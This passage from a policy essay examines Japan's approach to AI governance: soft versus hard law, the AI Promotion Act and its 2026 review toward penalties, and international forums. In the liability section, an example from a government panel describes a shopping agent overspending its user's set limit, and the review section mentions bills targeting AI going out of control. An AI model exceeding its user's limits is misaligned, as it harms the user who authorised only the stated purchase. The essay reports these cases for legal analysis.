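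Ema (2023), in *AI ガバナンスの課題と展望* ("Challenges and Prospects of AI Governance"), shows that soft law can also create conflicts. Governments and companies have produced so many non-binding frameworks and tools that businesses do not know which to follow. Some also duplicate the rules and management systems in a business's field. Many Japanese firms sell to other firms in long supply chains, so a supplier may have to satisfy a different framework for each customer.

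Soft law is also not always voluntary in practice. Ema notes that if a government buys only from companies that have AI principles and internal controls, these become a barrier to entry. Large firms can afford internal auditors and complaints desks more easily than start-ups can. A company might even deny that its product uses AI to avoid slow checks. Shiroyama's argument addresses only clashes between statutes, but soft law may prevent such a clash and still give companies overlapping work.

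Shiroyama also thinks that horizontal rules become more important as AI becomes more general-purpose, because they can regulate infrastructure that a whole society shares. This does not contradict his main argument, since horizontal rules can be soft, but it makes soft law's weaknesses more serious. If one model serves hospitals, banks and schools, a fault in it affects all of them, and each field's regulator sees only its own part.

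The AI Act has since partly tested the alternative. It became law in 2024, and in 2026 the EU amended it with the Digital Omnibus on AI before most duties for high-risk systems took effect. The new dates are December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2028 for those built into products the EU already regulates, according to Song (2026), in *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만* ("The EU Has Put Off Its High-Risk AI Rules to December 2027, but"). The EU kept 2 August 2026 as the start date for the powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, according to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*.

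These dates only partly fit Shiroyama's account. The rules for general-purpose models went ahead, which fits his view that such models make horizontal rules more important. But he would expect the most friction over products that already have vertical rules, and the EU postponed the duties for those products by 12 months, compared with 16 for stand-alone systems. The dates may also have little to do with friction between laws, because the EU's politicians defended the changes as simplification and protection for European competitiveness. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes mostly cosmetic and argues that the EU has only gained time. The amendment also simplifies duties for smaller organisations, as Philip Haynes explains in ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* (2026), so hard law can burden small firms much as Ema says soft law does.

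On balance, the argument supports relying on soft horizontal rules where a strong field regulator already exists, but much less so for general-purpose models. Shiroyama leaves open what should determine the mix, but names industry structure, a country's culture and institutions, and the demands of the technology as possible factors.

### Bringing in many disciplines

As concerns about a technology widen, a panel of technical experts covers a smaller share of them. Shiroyama's oldest example is the Asilomar conference of 1975, where about 140 people, most of them from the United States, agreed on how to contain experiments with recombinant DNA. Their agreement led to official American guidelines the next year. Critics later objected that the participants had considered too narrow a range of risks and included no social scientists or people from developing countries.

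Forty years later, an international summit on human genome editing drew a similar complaint from Sheila Jasanoff and Benjamin Hurlbut, who thought that scientists with technical questions had dominated it. In 2018 they proposed a "global observatory" to bring in people who study society. In 2020 the OECD set up an AI policy observatory with a network of experts from many fields. Shiroyama also wants governance to include vulnerable groups within countries, middle powers such as Japan, and the Global South, where AI may let countries skip stages of development.

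According to the project's final report, even within biotechnology, researchers who came to the field through genetic modification had very different ideas of safety and ethics from those who came through synthetic biology, which treats organisms more as something to design. A wider panel will reveal these differences, but someone still has to decide between them. Shiroyama's examples are mostly forums and networks, which have no authority to do so.

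### Incidents, audits and training

The last of the four responses concerns how to carry out principles. Shiroyama discusses three means, beginning with sharing information about incidents. When he wrote in March 2023, the OECD was designing a voluntary reporting system for AI. It feared that a compulsory one would discourage companies from reporting near misses. Shiroyama was unsure whether a voluntary system would work. In biotechnology, a detailed report might also help someone build a weapon.

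The OECD opened a public monitor of AI incidents in November 2023 and published a common framework for reporting them in February 2025. The monitor draws on news reports, so it does not depend on companies to report incidents. However, journalists seldom hear about near misses, and learning about those was the reason for preferring voluntary reports. iGEM's account of the Minnesota project is valuable because the organisation published its own failure even though nobody had been hurt.

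Audits are the second means. An auditor first verifies what an organisation does and can then certify it. People who work on AI audits disagree about whether to extend financial auditing or start from quality control for products. They also have to choose between internal and external auditors, and decide whether to audit ethics, economic security and human rights in supply chains separately or conduct a single audit of how a company governs itself. For biotechnology, Shiroyama considers the accounting that inspectors use to stop the diversion of nuclear material. Inspectors can measure uranium, but they need to understand a laboratory's purpose to tell whether it is for vaccines or weapons.

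At the 2020 workshop, the Dutch philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven had objected to the label "trustworthy AI". According to Japan Up Close, he said that a system goes on to "lead its own life" after it is certified, and that the people who buy, sell and use it may feel they bear no responsibility. To meet this objection, an audit would have to be repeated and include the users.

The remaining means is training, along with codes of conduct, prizes and competitions that make good behaviour normal. Shiroyama's main example is iGEM. For AI, he suggests that the Global Partnership on AI could contribute. France and Canada first sought agreement on the partnership in the G7, but the United States objected. It began in June 2020 with close links to the OECD, and its working groups covered responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation. In July 2024 it merged with the OECD's work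 on AI and kept its name. Slides from CSIS (2025), a Washington research institute, list a partnership expert centre in Tokyo.

*RCModel, a Risk Chain Model for Risk Reduction in AI Services* (Matsumoto and Ema, 2020) offers a more concrete tool. The final report counts the model among the project's results, but Takashi Matsumoto of the consultancy Deloitte Touche Tohmatsu and Arisa Ema wrote the paper, and they credit other funders. The model sorts the causes of a possible harm into three layers: the AI system, the company that provides the service, and the user. The analyst then draws a chain through the layers and looks for links where a safeguard would be cheap and effective.

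Their worked example is an imaginary company that uses AI to screen job applications. In one scenario, the system misjudges applicants of a particular sex, race, age or nationality. The chain begins with unbalanced training data, continues with a provider that does not warn recruiters about the bias, and ends with a recruiter who accepts the result. The company could rebalance the data, disclose the bias, or specify who makes the final decision. It does not have to take every measure, because several partial safeguards can together reduce the risk enough.

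*Case Study of Human Resources Development for AI Risk Management Using RCModel* (2024) describes research by the electronics company NEC and the University of Tokyo, under way since 2021, on training staff with the method. However, the method's three layers leave out job applicants in the hiring example. The "user" is the recruiter, and none of the proposed safeguards lets rejected applicants challenge the decision. The imaginary company also measures success by how many of the applicants its system passes go on to receive an offer, which doesn't account for good candidates the system turned away.

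## Japan in international AI rule-making, 2020 to 2026

In 2020 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, was studying whether it needed a treaty on AI. That year its committee on AI published a collection of expert papers, *Towards Regulation of AI Systems*. KAKEN lists a 27-page chapter in it by Arisa Ema and Shiroyama, "AI Governance in Japan". Japan had no AI statute at the time. The communications ministry's guidelines and the government's Social Principles of Human-Centric AI (2019) were non-binding, and the country relied on existing laws in fields such as medicine and transport.

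European readers probably expected more from the law. In the 2023 working paper, Shiroyama traces the EU's proposed AI Act to "digital constitutionalism", the idea that constitutional values such as basic rights, democracy and the rule of law should also govern digital life. Its supporters disagree about which private companies to bind and how strictly, but someone who starts from basic rights will find a voluntary guideline weak because a company may ignore it.

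*International Collaboration in AI Governance* (Ema, Ichikawa and colleagues, 2023) examined how Japan should respond to the Council of Europe's AI convention while governments were still negotiating it. The convention opened for signature in September 2024, and Japan signed in February 2025. It binds states but lets each choose how to deal with private companies, so Japan could sign without copying the EU's AI Act.

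### Data flows and the choice of forum

In 2019, Japan's government began to promote "data free flow with trust", the idea that data should cross borders freely as long as people can trust that it will be protected. Free flow and protection often conflict. A company that trains a diagnostic system on scans from several countries needs to move the scans across borders, but the patients' governments may want to restrict this to protect privacy, security or local industry.

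Shiroyama wrote two papers on this problem for a Japan Institute of International Affairs study group on links between the economy and security. The 2022 paper covers how to reconcile free data flows with other public goals, and the 2023 paper also covers which forums could do this. KAKEN also lists a talk on the 2023 paper's subject, for a Brazilian university and Japan House São Paulo.

The choice of forum can affect the rules that result. Trade negotiators tend to treat a privacy rule as a barrier that a government must justify, while a human rights body is more likely to start from privacy and ask why the data has to move. Shiroyama's working paper describes several kinds of forum for AI, which differ in how firmly they bind governments.

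| Forum | Example | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of governments | OECD and G20 principles of 2019 | Non-binding |
| Trade agreements | Digital Economy Partnership Agreement between Singapore, Chile and New Zealand | A treaty, but its AI article only asks the parties to "endeavour" |
| Bilateral councils | EU–US Trade and Technology Council, which published a joint AI roadmap in December 2022 | Non-binding |
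| Treaties for one field | The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, for self-driving cars | Binding, but only in that field |
| Standards bodies | The joint AI committee of ISO and IEC, two global standards organisations | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires the standard |

None of these combines firm duties with wide coverage. The trade agreement is a compromise that puts soft-law principles into a treaty, but only as something to aim for. Its parties are to promote AI governance frameworks and take account of internationally recognised principles, including transparency and fairness. On standards, Shiroyama reports a concern that European bodies will adopt versions that differ from the global ones. A company could then have to test the same product twice.

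### Middle powers and the Global South

Shiroyama ends the working paper by questioning its focus on the United States and the EU. He notes that other countries use these technologies too, and points in particular to the part that middle powers such as Japan and Singapore have played in AI principles and "defence agreements". The latter is probably a misprint for "trade agreements", which sounds almost the same in Japanese and matches the paper's earlier examples.

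Shiroyama calls the middle powers' role interesting but doesn't say what they could achieve. His history of biotechnology includes a case that helps to judge this. In 1999, at Japan's proposal, Codex set up a special task force on the safety of genetically modified food. General principles followed in 2003, but they did not end the split between the EU and the United States. As with its 2016 proposal on AI, Japan started a discussion and helped it reach common principles, but could not make the larger powers regulate alike.

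Shiroyama has called for including the Global South in AI rule-making. Japan has done much of its work on AI rules in the G7, which has no members from the Global South, and the OECD, which has few. A middle power can therefore mediate between the United States and the European Union and still leave most of the world's AI users without a say in the rules.

### The G7 and the Hiroshima AI Process

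Japan held the G7 presidency again in 2023. Two months before the summit, Shiroyama's institute at the University of Tokyo, the Institute for Future Initiatives, published its advice in *Pathways to AI Governance Coordination* (2023). The institute's AI Governance Project issued the text and Ema edited it. Shiroyama is not a named author, but he is on a long list of people who gave feedback, along with staff of the OECD and several companies. A grant he led paid for part of the research. The recommendations are the project's, though they overlap with his work.

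The project asked the G7 to respect two principles: AI should comply with human rights and democratic values, and rules should fit the field and region in which people use it. It then proposed four joint actions:

- set international standards for assessing and managing risk;
- support research on how people and AI work together;
- teach people to use and govern AI;
- support forums where governments, companies and citizens can share knowledge.

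The project wanted any AI system supervised by a person to produce its output slowly enough for that person to follow. It also wanted a system for investigating accidents, and credit, such as certification, for organisations that share information about incidents. Offering credit is a practical response to Shiroyama's doubt about voluntary incident reporting, because it gives companies a reason to take part.

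An addendum on generative AI was more cautious, warning that strict early rules could keep small companies out of the market and leave it to a few large ones.

In May 2023 the G7 leaders started the Hiroshima AI Process, which focused mainly on generative AI. By October they had agreed on guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers of the most advanced systems. The code asks developers to look for risks before release, watch for misuse afterwards, share information about incidents and help people recognise AI-generated content. In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting framework in which companies answer standard questions about how they follow the code, and the OECD publishes their answers.

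The reporting framework is a step from principles to practice because outsiders can compare what companies say about the same subject. However, the reports are still the companies' own accounts, and a developer that doesn't submit one faces no penalty. The timing alone does not show that the institute influenced the process, since governments around the world were reacting to ChatGPT that spring.

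### A promotion law and its review

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, and the law took full effect on 1 September. *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討* (2026) ("AI Law Review Considers Safety Duties for High-Performance AI and Orders Backed by Penalties"), from the news site 日本時事新聞 (Nihon Jiji Shimbun), describes its main provisions. The Act created a headquarters of all cabinet ministers under the prime minister and called for a basic plan on AI. Under Article 7, businesses that use AI should cooperate with government policy. Under Article 16, the government collects information, analyses cases in which improper development or use of AI has infringed people's rights, and responds with guidance, advice or other necessary measures. Neither article carries a penalty, so although the Act is hard law in form, it works much like soft law for companies.

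The government adopted its first basic plan for AI in December 2025 and published a draft revision six months later. According to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*, the government used the draft to stress the growing danger of cyberattacks that exploit AI, with models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind, and to promise closer cooperation with foreign agencies and developers. In July 2026 parliament made it easier to use personal data to develop AI and added safeguards against misuse, as Tuoi Tre News' *Japan eases privacy rules to boost AI development* (2026) reports.

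A working group under the Cabinet Office began to review the Act on 28 October. Shiroyama is not one of its seven members. The chair is Joji Shishido, a University of Tokyo law professor who had also given feedback on the 2023 advice to the G7. At the first meeting, members remarked that Article 16 worked in some places but not in others, and that it applies only after someone's rights have been infringed. They also noted that the laws for particular fields apply close to the point of use, so they do not cover a model while a company is developing and testing it.

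The group published a draft outline of its conclusions on 18 November. In it, 日本時事新聞 reports, the group disclosed that some companies had not cooperated with government inquiries under Article 16, though it did not name them. Its proposal would work in steps:

1. A company that provides AI above a certain level of capability must take measures to keep it safe.
2. It must report serious harm and answer the government's requests for information.
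3. If its measures are inadequate, the government can recommend changes and then order them.
4. If it fails to report or disobeys an order, it faces a penalty.

The group calls this penalty "indirect" because poor safety measures would not themselves be an offence, and a company would first get the chance to correct them. The approach is lenient on honest mistakes, but it depends on the government finding out about a problem in time to issue an order. The group also wants to expand the role of Japan's AI Safety Institute, which evaluates models.

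The proposed duties would apply only to AI that could cause serious disruption, either because it behaves unexpectedly or because someone misuses it for cyberattacks or for terrorism with weapons such as chemical or nuclear ones. They would cover foreign providers if people in Japan use their systems to a certain extent. A business that only builds another company's model into its own service would probably have lighter duties.

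The group had not yet decided where to set the capability threshold. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took at least 10²⁵ computing operations, and California's law starts at 10²⁶. One member warned that the computing power needed for a given capability will fall, so a threshold based on computing power would gradually miss dangerous models. Japan might therefore have to test what models can do.

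On 27 November a government panel outlined the bill. Jiji Press (2026) reports in *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* that the government wants to submit it to parliament early and apparently has OpenAI and Anthropic in mind. A Kyodo report, which Sina (2026) carried as *日本拟修改人工智能法* ("Japan Plans to Revise Its AI Law"), adds that the bill is meant to address threats such as AI going out of control in unexpected ways. In 2017 the ministry's subcommittee under Shiroyama used "loss of control" mainly for attacks and faults that bring down linked systems, whereas the new wording puts more weight on the AI's own behaviour.

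Faisal (2026), in *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth*, puts the maximum fine at 100 million yen, about $628,000, with up to a year in prison for individuals. Jiji gives no amounts. If Faisal's figures are right, the fine would be small for a large developer. The EU can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide sales, or $300 million for a company with sales of $10 billion. On-site inspections and the threat of prison would probably matter more than the Japanese fine.

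### Liability and rules that hinder AI

While one group was drafting new duties, others were looking for existing regulations to relax. According to 日本時事新聞, a council that first met on 22 October asked companies which regulations hindered them. A panel of 12 experts under that council, also chaired by Shishido, first met on 24 November. A report is expected as early as June 2027, according to Jiji Press's *Japan Govt Panel Kicks Off Talks on AI Liability* (2026).

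The panel's first subject is who pays when an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks for its user, does something the user did not want. 日本時事新聞 describes an example from the panel's papers in which a customer tells a shopping agent to buy one pair of earphones for no more than 20,000 yen, and the agent orders a pair for 50,000. One company built the ordering function, another offers the agent to the public, and a shop has accepted the order. A customer whose human assistant overspent this way might still have to pay if the shop had good reason to believe the assistant had permission. But an AI system cannot hold legal rights or duties, so it is unclear how far the rule on human agents applies.

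Shiroyama had warned in 2018 that nobody might end up responsible, a situation the panel's papers call a "vacuum of responsibility". The papers also list insurance and accident investigation, both of which he had suggested, among the matters to study.

The other subject is work that the law reserves for qualified people. According to the papers, it is usually acceptable for a professional to use AI as an aid, but a company that sells the public an AI substitute for the professional may well be breaking the law. The rules now require at least two doctors to read the images from public health screening, and one change under consideration would allow a single doctor to do so if AI supports the process. A separate council on regulatory reform will study AI in licensed professions and self-driving taxis, with a report due around May 2027, according to 日本時事新聞.

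Under the panel's draft principles, public policy should generally favour a technology once someone has confirmed that it is at least as accurate and safe as a person. The draft also says that people who cannot or do not want to use AI must still receive the services they need. This addresses a problem the 2017 assessment identified but did not solve, which was that a rescue plan reached people without phones last. However, this is still only a principle, and someone would have to pay for the staff who serve people who do not use AI.

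### The meeting in France

Sanae Takaichi, who proposed the AI principles in 2016 as communications minister, was prime minister by the time of the review. On 28 October she announced a new high-level dialogue on AI with Germany, according to News On Japan's *Japan and Germany Agree to Launch New AI Dialogue Framework*. On 9 November she took part in an international meeting on AI security hosted by France. She called for closer cooperation and said Japan would review the AI Promotion Act, but did not sign the final document, as Ziegler (2026) reports in *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu* ("Japan's Prime Minister Calls for More AI Safety but Does Not Agree to International Rules").

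France published the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), which six countries and ten companies signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents, but the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The French group CeSIA said the text was too weak, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

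Japan's absence is surprising because the Paris Call resembles the kind of non-binding agreement that Japan has promoted since 2016. Takaichi's government was drafting stricter AI rules at home, so the absence does not show that she opposed such rules. The United States did not sign either, and Japan may have preferred to keep working through the G7, where both are members, though this is a guess about Takaichi's motives. The practical effect is probably small because the text requires little, but a country that wants to mediate between larger powers loses some influence when it stays outside a new agreement.

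### Was soft law enough?

Shiroyama credits soft law with speed and flexibility. Citing the American authors Ryan Hagemann, Jennifer Huddleston Skees and Adam Thierer, he adds that it leaves room for innovation and helps people reach real agreement. Japan's record supports part of this. The G7 included both EU countries that wanted binding law and the United States, which had no comparable law. Its members still agreed on the Hiroshima code within months, and a treaty would have taken much longer.

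Tagui Ichikawa of Hitotsubashi University wrote for CSIS in 2025 that Japan's 2022 AI strategy referred to governance far less often than comparable strategies other countries announced between 2020 and 2022. The number of references indicates how much attention the strategy gave governance, but doesn't measure results. Still, it raises the possibility that Japan relied on soft law partly because governance was a low priority, and not only because it judged soft law to be better.

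The companies that spoke to the working group in November were also divided. Anthropic's Japanese branch said that voluntary efforts were not enough and supported binding rules for the most advanced developers. It asked Japan to count reports under the Hiroshima process towards any legal duty to report. Google warned against rigid rules and opposed requirements that companies must meet before releasing a model. SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer, feared that rules which did not reach foreign companies would burden only domestic ones. Each company has an interest in the outcome, so the strongest evidence against the voluntary approach is still that some companies did not answer the government's inquiries.

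Much of the plan for penalties fits Shiroyama's model of soft rules across fields and hard rules within them. This comparison is an inference from his 2023 paper, which predates the Act, not his own judgement of the bill. The working group rejects a general law for all AI risks and keeps existing laws and guidelines as the normal method. Shiroyama never claimed that soft law was enough on its own, and he expected rules across fields to become more important as AI became more general-purpose.

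Shiroyama's explanation of why the arrangement works fits general-purpose models less well. He argued that soft general rules avoid clashes with strong laws in particular fields, but the working group's members pointed out that no such law covers the development of these models. A guideline therefore has little to clash with, and no regulator to back it. The bill would fill this gap with hard law that applies according to a model's capability and a few named dangers. Like horizontal regulation, it would apply across fields, but it would not cover most AI.

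The refusals under Article 16 also affect the part of Shiroyama's framework that depends on early detection and feedback. Officials cannot adjust a rule to address problems they never hear about, and companies have reasons not to report them. A duty to report, with a penalty for failing to do so, would support his method better than the present Act does. The bill would probably still leave many near misses unreported, because the draft outline requires companies to report only serious harm on their own initiative and other incidents only when the government asks.
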